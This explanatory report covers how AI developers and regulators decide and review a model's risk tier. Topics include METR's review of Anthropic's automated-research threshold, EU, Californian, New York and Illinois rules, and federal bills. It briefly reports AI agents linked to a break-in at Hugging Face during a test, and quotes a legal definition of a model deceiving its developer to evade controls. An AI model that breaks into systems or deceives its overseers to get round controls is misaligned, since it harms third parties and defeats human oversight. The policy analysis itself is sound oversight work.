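| A doubling must be the best estimate | Narrowly not met, because the estimate is 1.9 |
| Anthropic must be unable to rule out a doubling | Met, because the interval extends to 2.8 |
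| Anthropic must expect a doubling | Depends on its forecasts |

Anthropic's policy applies whether the company observes a doubling or expects one, but it doesn't specify how sure the company has to be. In 2025, Anthropic applied the "cannot rule out" standard to Claude Opus 4's weapons capabilities. If it had applied the same standard to automated research, the figures METR saw would have been enough to meet the threshold.

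The choice of baseline adds more uncertainty. METR compared the recent rate with Anthropic's own earlier rate, mostly from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy requires a comparison with progress made without significant help from AI. If AI was already helping in 2025, the proper baseline is lower than METR's and the true ratio is higher, while the ratio is lower if Anthropic had a faster stretch before AI was of much use. The estimate is so close to two that a small change in the baseline could move it past two.

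METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) applies this evidence to the August decision. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but disagreed about what it called Anthropic's "early warning threshold", which it thought the models had plausibly crossed by 15 July. These positions are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

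METR's sharpest criticism was that the public report, compared with the private one, understated how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's progress. Anthropic had told the public that the acceleration was "less than a factor of 2". Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Anthropic's statement was therefore true, but readers could not have known from it that the company was within 2% of its threshold.

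This is good evidence for giving reviewers private data, because nobody could have found the problem from the published text. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic made the wrong decision in August, because most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then. The fairer complaint is that Anthropic published a "no" when its own figures put the models close to the threshold and left doubt about whether they had crossed it.

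### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's reports. METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed the detailed description of the data METR had seen, and its forecasts for future models. Cotra says the redactions also cover METR's reasons for believing that AI is now the main cause of the acceleration, and thezvi says they cover its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that the public would have to rely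 on its judgement far more than is ideal.

Anthropic said it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason for secrecy than most companies have, because if faster AI research is dangerous, explaining how to speed it up adds to the danger. But the same details are also worth a great deal of money to a company about to sell shares, and outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic made any particular cut for safety or commercial reasons.

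Anthropic made no redactions to a review that METR published two weeks earlier, although it could have vetoed the review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. They described their work as relatively lightweight, so it probably contained less to protect. Deeper access gave METR much stronger grounds for its conclusions in November, but METR could show readers a smaller share of those grounds.

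METR's embedded staff at Anthropic now work under terms that allow only narrow redactions. Those terms did not apply to either review. If they had applied to the November assessment, METR could have publicly challenged individual redactions.

### The November determination

The sequence of events doesn't show that METR's review caused the new determination Anthropic announced on 10 November. Anthropic had already warned on 2 November, three days before METR published anything, that it might meet the threshold imminently. The announcement can still look like a concession to METR, especially since the company also deleted a line stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

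METR's influence could still explain the timing, as could Anthropic's own results or its plans to sell shares. METR had finished its work at the company on 29 October, and Anthropic staff had been meeting its researchers for weeks. Both groups were looking at the same data, which had been changing quickly. In September, according to thezvi, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and by the end of October the company had finished training two more models. It could have reached its determination from these results alone. It was also preparing to sell shares, and investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus.

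METR mostly examined past progress, while Anthropic based its determination on expected progress and said explicitly that it did not rely on what it had observed from current models. The determination therefore did not contradict Anthropic's finding, in the previous day's system card, that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold. Anthropic also found in that system card that the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers.

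There is a good case for letting expectations count. Anthropic notes in its prospectus that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators". A model's benchmark scores reflect research that its developer did months earlier, so a company that waits for them to confirm a doubling will learn of it late. Anthropic admitted in the 2 November amendment that this had happened to it before.

Expectations are also much harder to check. An outsider with access can recalculate a ratio from past scores, as METR did with the 1.97, but can only judge whether a forecast is reasonable. The public can't even do that, because Anthropic redacted its forecasts from METR's report. It also didn't disclose which future models it had in mind, how much faster it expected progress to become, or when. The lack of detail matters less than it would for a "not met" finding, since a company has little to gain from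 declaring too early that it has crossed a danger threshold. It could matter more if Anthropic later used an unpublished forecast to argue that it was below the threshold again.

### Does the determination require an external review?

Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is significantly redacted. The automated research threshold is supposed to define "highly capable", so the 10 November announcement might seem to meet the first condition automatically.

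The clause may not apply, because it refers to a model and Anthropic has not named one that meets the threshold. Its newest released model does not. On a strict reading, Anthropic could therefore say that it had met the threshold and still have no highly capable model for a risk report to cover. On a broader reading, the clause covers every model that contributes to the doubled rate, including the unreleased ones.

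The broader reading fits the policy better. Anthropic writes that the threshold "is intended to reflect our definition of *highly capable* models", and it deliberately included acceleration in that threshold. If only a model that could replace the whole research staff counted, the acceleration test would have no effect on external review. But Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has the power to interpret unclear passages.

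Even on the broader reading, the determination alone does not require a review, because Anthropic announced it in a prospectus and the duty applies to risk reports. Its next report is due by mid-February 2027, six months after the last one. If Anthropic redacts that report as heavily as it redacted METR's, the second half of the condition will be easy to satisfy. METR's November review can't take the place of a new one, because it covered a report about models from before 15 July. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could avoid the argument over wording by requesting a review of the next report anyway.

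The determination does bring forward other work Anthropic has planned. The company intends to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and internal attacks on its own safeguards meant to find more weaknesses than its public bounty programme. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary that cites the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic has activated part of its policy, without specifying which part. In the 10 November filing, Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications".

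### Anthropic's reply and its critics

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, replied to METR on the day it published. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say by how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought they were the right decision because publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap". He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its policy.

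Investors learned of the change in the safety determination first, through a prospectus. Zinner, writing two days after the filing, found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A company can have legal reasons to put such news in a prospectus promptly, but few people who follow AI safety would look for it there.

Cotra went further than METR's review. From reading the public assessment, she thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, though she stressed that this was her own opinion and that she had not seen the unredacted text. Her view is compatible with that of the METR researchers who leaned towards "not crossed", because they were judging the position in July and she was judging it in November, after several more months of fast progress. It does depend on treating 1.9 as close enough to 2, and METR's earlier rate as close enough to the policy's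 baseline. Both choices are reasonable, but the policy doesn't require either.

According to Techkoll, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a statement on 18 November condemning Anthropic for pursuing AI that can build itself. Its chair, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that self-improving AI was the company's competitive advantage. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as AI takes over more of its work, which complicates the accusation. But the tension he describes is real. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for the industry to slow down, while METR was still inside the company measuring how much the company had sped up.

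thezvi gave Anthropic credit for allowing the investigation at all and would have accepted the redactions as its price, though he wanted fewer of them. He also endorsed a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena the company for the rest, which would let legislators read the evidence without handing it to Anthropic's competitors.

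## What does the law require when a model's capabilities change?

As of December 2026, no law makes anyone outside an AI company responsible for deciding a model's tier. The European Union comes closest. Developers that follow its code of practice must reassess a released model, usually with outside evaluators, when its capabilities change materially, and must send the results to a regulator. California requires large developers to publish their thresholds and follow their own rules, but largely lets them decide when a model has changed enough to matter. New York and Illinois will soon require developers to publish thresholds and follow their own rules too. The UK has no comparable statute. The US federal government has a voluntary accord, and bills that would go further have not become law.

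### The European Union's tiers

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) divides these models into capability tiers, which the Act does not do. Companies can choose to follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, and a company that rejects it still has the Act's duties. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

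The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces that chapter in full. Signatories must define measurable capability tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each signatory chooses where its tiers begin, but at least one tier must lie above the model's current level.

GPT-6 Astra is already in OpenAI's highest cybersecurity tier, so OpenAI needs to add a higher one for EU purposes. Anthropic also needs to add cybersecurity tiers, because its own policy has no cybersecurity threshold. Both companies can put the extra tiers in a separate document for regulators. A company must also estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier any of its models has reached, and allow a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation.

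### What reopens an assessment in the EU

Before releasing a model, a signatory gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a Model Report. It explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning fail. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the reasoning has been "materially undermined". The Code gives five examples:

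1. One of the conditions the company listed has come true.
2. The model's capabilities, behaviour or resources have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power for each task.
3. People are using the model, or building it into other products, in materially different ways.
4. The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
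5. Better evaluation methods or other developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially wrong.

A company that took this list seriously would have to respond to nearly anything that can make a tier out of date, including a stronger harness that someone else built. The weakness is that the company itself judges what is "material" and whether its grounds are reasonable.

An update requires a full new risk assessment, although the company can reuse any parts that are still appropriate. The deadlines depend on what happened.

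| Event | Deadline under the Code |
|---|---|
| The company deliberately changes a model on the market | Finish the assessment and the updated report before releasing the change |
| The company learns of other grounds for an update | A "reasonable" time |
| Nothing in particular happens, but the model is among the company's most capable | Updated report at least every six months, with exceptions |
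| The company approves an updated report | Give it to the AI Office within five business days |
| The model contributes to serious disruption of critical infrastructure | First incident report within two days of learning of the model's role |
| The model contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach | Within five days |
| The model contributes to a death | Within 10 days |
| The model contributes to other serious harm | Within 15 days |

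If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company can delay an updated report by up to 15 business days, provided it sends an interim version at once. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public gets at most a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

OpenAI's exceptions to the six-month rule come from the Code. One applies to a model that has not changed. A company can't use it after adding a significant tool, because the Code counts changes in both a model's abilities and its "affordances", such as access to tools.

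The Code also limits how long a company can rely on a mistaken assessment. A company can test a model less if it is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. If the reference model later proves riskier than the company thought and loses that status, the company has six months to find another suitable reference or complete the testing it skipped. Six months is a long time for a dangerous model to remain on the market, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has no such deadline for models derived from one that OpenAI wrongly rated below High.

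### Outside tests and the Commission's own powers

Under the Code, every full assessment must include tests by qualified evaluators who are independent of the company, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is about as safe as a reference model, or safer. The second is for a company that searches early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and still can't appoint anyone qualified. That company may proceed, but it must treat the missing tests as a source of extra uncertainty.

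The second exception is reasonable while so few evaluators exist. It also gives a company some room to reject applicants as unqualified, though the company must justify itself to the AI Office.

Evaluators must have adequate access, information and time. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of enough time for most risks, and SecureBio had four days with Astra. Because the figure is only an example, a shorter test doesn't automatically break the Code, but a company would have to explain why four days were enough.

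After release, a signatory must also give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, that version's reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These terms are much better than those many evaluators have negotiated.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter's risk management standard far beyond current industry practice. But the evaluators only supply evidence for the company, which decides whether the risk is acceptable. The company must tell the AI Office whether and how the evaluators' findings influenced that decision.

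The AI Act itself lets the AI Office evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents the Commission has requested are not enough to judge compliance or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. The office can demand access to the model through its programming interface or by other means, including source code. The Commission can then require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

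Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

This is the strongest power any of these governments has to check a tier decision, because the Commission does not need the developer's consent. Whether it can act quickly depends on its staff. In a statement published with the Code in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter said the AI Office's safety unit should grow to 100 people. They also warned that nobody there had the job of following frontier AI development.

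### California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists the law's main duties: publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new model, send risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

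These large developers must describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, and those thresholds may have several tiers. The state doesn't set the thresholds or require a particular number of them, but it requires a company to follow its own framework and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. If Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons were part of its framework under this law, Anthropic would have to publicly explain any material rewording.

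A developer must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of an existing model. The developer explains in its framework how it decides whether a version counts as substantially modified, so it could adopt a definition that covers new weights but not new tools. The report must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but a developer can lawfully report that none were.

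California separately requires large developers to provide summaries, every three months by default, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The deadline for reporting incidents is 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025) of up to $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

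In September 2026, California passed two laws about who may check AI models. The governor approved SB 813 on 9 September (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). According to CIO Dive, it sets out how independent verification organisations can assess whether AI models comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Neither law appears to require a frontier developer to hire a verification organisation or an auditor.

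SB 813 could still matter for tier decisions. The California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier version of the bill describes audits of compliance with state law and audits that assess a model against an "advanced safety standard". The second kind could check a model's tier if someone wrote a standard for testing dangerous capabilities. State-designated auditors would then exist before any law required their work, which would partly answer the objection that nobody is available to do it.

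### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it to follow California's approach closely, with published frameworks and reports. However, it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers would have to register from November.

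Illinois passed its own law, SB 315, in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws are similar enough to form a de facto national standard, because developers operate in all three states. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its requirements for safety frameworks and audits begin a year later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These thresholds are far below those in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so a model could fall below OpenAI's High tier and still pose a catastrophic risk under the Act. A company that assessed its models only against its own tiers might miss risks that Illinois expects it to manage.

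Illinois sets the same 72-hour deadline as New York for reporting incidents, but defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most of the definition requires a death, an injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in might not have qualified. It fits the EU Code much better, since the Code mentions cyberattacks. OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July.

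From 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency. The statement covers the company's identity, ownership and contacts, so a change in a model's capability tier would not require a new one.

### An audit can pass a model in the wrong tier

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. According to Latham & Watkins (2026), neither California nor New York had an equivalent requirement when the governor signed the law. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification, but the auditor mainly checks whether the company followed the rules.

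Suppose a company's framework puts a model in a higher tier if it succeeds at 50% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test. The company runs the test as promised, records 40% and publishes the result. An auditor could confirm this and find the company fully compliant. If a better harness would have raised the score to 80%, the model is still in the wrong tier. A company could also choose the right tier but fail its audit because it published the report late.

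The Illinois auditor could examine a tier decision itself in one way. The auditor checks compliance with a whole section of the act, including its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and so could ask whether the company's evidence supported its claim that a model was below a threshold. But the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which would protect most honest mistakes. The law also entitles the auditor to documents and other "materials", but doesn't explicitly include access to the model. An auditor who only reads the company's results can notice that a test was missing but can't find out what the model would have scored on it.

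The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old system.

The auditor must be able to see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. Illinois officials may therefore see less of the evidence than the auditor did, while the EU's AI Office receives the developer's own report nearly in full.

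Latham & Watkins puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version of the bill that the Illinois Senate passed applied these penalties to companies that skipped the audit or broke their own frameworks.

Illinois would also let a company comply instead with an equivalent federal law that the state designates. To qualify, that law must require independent audits of the company's "assessment of catastrophic risks". Such an audit would come closer to checking the model's capability tier than the state's own audit does, but no federal law yet meets this requirement.

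### The White House accord, the UK and securities law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. A company could ask its auditor to examine tier decisions, but it would have no legal duty to do so or to publish the findings.

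The UK government has more technical expertise than most governments, but no law requires developers to use it. A developer that has let AISI test a model doesn't have to submit the model for retesting when it changes. A government update on AI in September listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

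US securities law does not address AI safety, but it can force a company to disclose a threshold decision. The public learned of Anthropic's determination on automated research because companies must describe material risks in a prospectus. Once listed, a company must also keep investors informed in quarterly and annual reports.

The test is whether a reasonable investor would consider the information important. A Critical rating that delayed a company's main product would probably qualify, while a reclassification that only added a few filters might not. US rules require listed companies to report certain events within four business days, but a change of capability tier isn't one of them. A company could usually wait for its next regular report unless its silence made an earlier statement misleading. Even when a company disclosed a change, investors might not see the evidence for it. A private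 company that isn't selling shares to the public wouldn't have these reporting duties.

### The legal duties compared

| Regime and status in December 2026 | Does it recognise tiers? | What reopens the assessment? | Is outside evaluation required? | Who receives what? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code; fines possible since August 2026 | Yes, in the Code; the company defines them | Material changes, incidents, better tests; six-monthly updates for top models | Yes under the Code, with two exceptions | Nearly unredacted report to the AI Office; sometimes a public summary | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
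| California SB 53; in force | Yes, but optional | Release of a new or "substantially modified" model | No | Framework and model reports to the public; summaries on internal use to the state | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405; signed in September 2026 | Not directly | Nothing specific to a changed model | No; they regulate those who offer it | Auditors join a state register | Not tied to a tier decision |
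| New York RAISE Act; takes effect in January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | No | Public reports; incidents to the state | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315; takes effect in January 2027, audits from 2028 | Yes, but optional | Release of a new or "substantially modified" model | Annual audit of compliance, no required test of the model | Public reports; redacted audit to the public and the state | $1 million, then $3 million |
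| White House accord; signed in September 2026 | No legal requirement | No legal requirement | Promised auditor, unenforceable | No legal requirement | None |
| UK; no frontier AI statute | No | Nothing | No | Voluntary sharing with AISI | None |

### A new tool and a doubled score

A hypothetical large American developer has signed the EU Code and sells its most capable model in all these places. It plans to add a tool on Monday 1 March 2027 that lets the model run code across many machines. The model's weights will stay the same. In the company's tests, the tool raises the model's success rate on simulated cyberattacks from 20% to 40%. The company believes the model remains in its current tier.

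In the EU, the company would almost certainly have to reassess the model before launching the tool. The Code lists new tools as a possible cause of material change, and a doubled score is strong evidence of such a change. The company also couldn't treat the new version as "similarly safe" to the old one, because that exception allows only minor increases in the relevant scores.

The company would therefore need outside evaluators. If they took 20 business days, they would have to start by 1 February. If the company first had to find them through a public call of the same length, it would have to open the call by 4 January (ignoring public holidays). If the company approved the updated report on Friday 26 February, the report would have to reach the AI Office by 5 March, four days after the launch. The AI Office could investigate, but the company wouldn't need its permission to launch.

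The company might argue that its original assessment had already allowed for this tool, with a wide enough safety margin, and that its reasoning still held. That argument could be legitimate if the company had tested a similar tool before the first release, but it would be hard to defend if nobody had expected the score to double.

| Who might have to be told? | What and when? | Must an outsider check? |
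|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | An updated report, within five business days of the company's approval; the assessment itself before launch | Yes, by testing the model, unless the company searched and found nobody qualified |
| The public, under the three state laws | A new model report by 1 March, if the company considers the model "substantially modified" | No |
| State agencies | Nothing about the score itself; an incident report only if a critical safety incident follows | No |
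| Investors | The change, if it is material and the company is listed or selling shares to the public | No |
| The White House and the UK government | Nothing | No |

Illinois wouldn't yet require an audit in March 2027. An auditor hired in 2028 might never examine this decision, because the company wouldn't be legally required to have and follow a framework until January 2028.

If a customer builds the tool instead, the state laws probably require no new report, because the developer hasn't released a modified model. Under the EU Code, the developer must still update its report within a reasonable time of learning that the tool has undermined its earlier reasoning. It must also monitor how people use the model, so it can't avoid this duty by staying unaware of the tool.

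If the new score puts the model in a higher tier, the company has further obligations. An EU signatory can only continue offering the model if it finds the risks acceptable, with extra safeguards if necessary. In California, the company must apply the safeguards its own framework promises for that tier, even if they are minimal.

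## When should outside evidence be required, and what should be published?

The case for outside evidence is strongest when a developer wants to relax its safeguards or dismiss a warning, and weakest when it wants to tighten them. Most of the public argument in late 2026 is about the broader question of whether anyone should have to check a powerful new model before it is released, and who should be able to stop the release.

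### Four positions

The lightest approach, which California has put into law, lets the developer decide but requires it to explain its decision. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 relies on cooperation. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order directs agencies to design a framework through which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and it rules out mandatory licensing. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Trump has warned strict rules could slow American progress, and that he argues for lighter ones because China might catch up.

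The best argument for this approach is that developers know their models best and can act within days, while a slow or mistaken regulator could hold back useful products. But readers can only object to evidence they can see. A voluntary system can also become compulsory in practice without clear rules. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the administration's framework a "de facto" licensing system and noted that the government had not published it, so outsiders could not be sure which models it covered.

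Anthropic's policy and the EU's code of practice require an outside check only after a defined trigger, though Anthropic's trigger is much narrower.

The main argument for triggers is that evaluators are scarce and most models are not dangerous. Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will have passed 10^26 training operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, or roughly one more each week. Maldonado calls audits and reports for harmless models a "compliance tax" and wants CAISI to define frontier models by their capabilities. This is an objection to broad rules rather than to outside checks. The weakness of triggers is that someone, usually the developer, has to notice them.

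If every frontier model had to be independently tested before release, developers could not decide when outside testing happens. Anthropic argued for this in an earlier statement on third-party testing. It called tests under its own policy "insufficient" because they relied on decisions by single private companies, and said a trusted regime would have to cover everyone developing frontier systems. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a similar testing process led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Universal testing can catch errors that nobody suspected, and no company can avoid it by staying quiet. But it also uses scarce evaluators on models that may not need them.

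The strictest approach gives a regulator or licensed body the final decision. Representative Pramila Jayapal would require high-risk systems to be shown safe in government testing facilities and federally approved before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The basic reason, as Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer, is that outside tests are of limited use if a company doesn't have to listen to the testers. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) compare AI with food and medicines, whose manufacturers cannot be the only judges of safety. They also want independent bodies to help set the thresholds.

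Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that the regulator would then be the single point of failure. He also expects the largest AI companies to write the rules and keep competitors out, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports. Both risks are serious in a system with one powerful agency, but smaller where several accredited bodies can check a model and publish their disagreements.

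### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic's chief executive moved towards the strictest position during 2026. In June he called for a government power to block dangerous releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, describes them in more detail:

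1. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and regulators could block release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators with employee-like access would work inside the companies.
4. A significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before contributing to research on better models.
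5. The law would prevent companies from training or deploying models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The fifth principle would give threshold decisions legal force, so it would matter much more who makes them. In Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*, Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, says that Amodei concedes the necessary capability measures are still in development, and that nobody can enforce a block until they exist. This is a strong objection to an automatic block based on a score, but a weaker one to the second principle, under which a regulator could weigh all the evidence.

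The waiting period is meant to slow the use of AI to build better AI, but it would also help evaluators. Sixty days is enough for an outside evaluation of 20 business days, with time to repeat surprising results. Anthropic is trying a voluntary wait of 14 days, which is too short for such an evaluation.

Amodei's critics disagree about whether he goes too far or not far enough. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The conservative blog Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that the likely auditors have funding and personal ties to Anthropic. In September, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) had already questioned whether the industry should police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow.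 The concern about ties is a reason for someone other than the developer to choose the evaluator, whatever Amodei's motives.

Anthropic has also been less consistent than Amodei's November essay suggests. thezvi reports that Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticized a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress. Calvin thought the bill would override significant parts of state law and set an "enormously high bar" for the government to block a model. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. In the essay, he asks for a federal minimum that states can exceed, and for companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the new rules.

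### The federal bills

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describe several competing bills. The table compares them with Jayapal's framework and the bill by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler that MeriTalk covers.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirement | Who could stop a model? |
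|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July | Independent audits, incident reports, continuing safety assessments | Commerce Secretary, if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | Introduced in November | Review by the National Security Agency (NSA) before first release and after substantial modifications | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations |
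| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July | Ability to shut a system down; incident reports within 15 days | Department of Homeland Security, after a covered incident |
| National AI Charter Act (Jayapal) | Framework only | A federal charter and government testing | Federal government, by refusing approval |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September | Pause on advanced development until a safety agency exists | Congress, through the ban itself |

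The FRONTIER Act has the widest support in the industry. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a senior OpenAI executive endorsed the bill's plan for third-party reviews. The bill's sponsors want to limit the burden to the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding their own substantive duties on audits, risk transparency and incident reports. One sponsor, Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would preserve state laws that are more protective.

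Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. Under his bill, the NSA would have 30 days to complete its review, with a possible 30-day extension. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but the hardest reviews are the most likely to miss the deadline.

The AI Kill Switch Act shows how a badly drawn trigger can miss the event that prompted it. Its sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in began during a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, but the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured tests.

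Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear.

### What experts preferred in 2024

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts about thresholds in autumn 2024. Its authors worked at Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, they agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and disagreed most strongly with the statement that AI companies alone should set them (−1.43).

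The experts preferred accredited third parties (with a score of 1.28) to state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79) for verifying whether a system exceeds a threshold. A statement that also allowed unaccredited auditors scored only 0.46 and was among the five most disputed. The experts wanted checks at regular intervals (1.41) almost as much as before release (1.46), and also favoured checking each new version (1.30) and checking after release (1.04).

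Participants more strongly supported telling an independent public body that a model had crossed a capability threshold (1.16) than telling the public that a system had crossed any threshold (0.81). Participants from companies supported notifying a public body much less than everyone else did (0.5 compared with 1.33).

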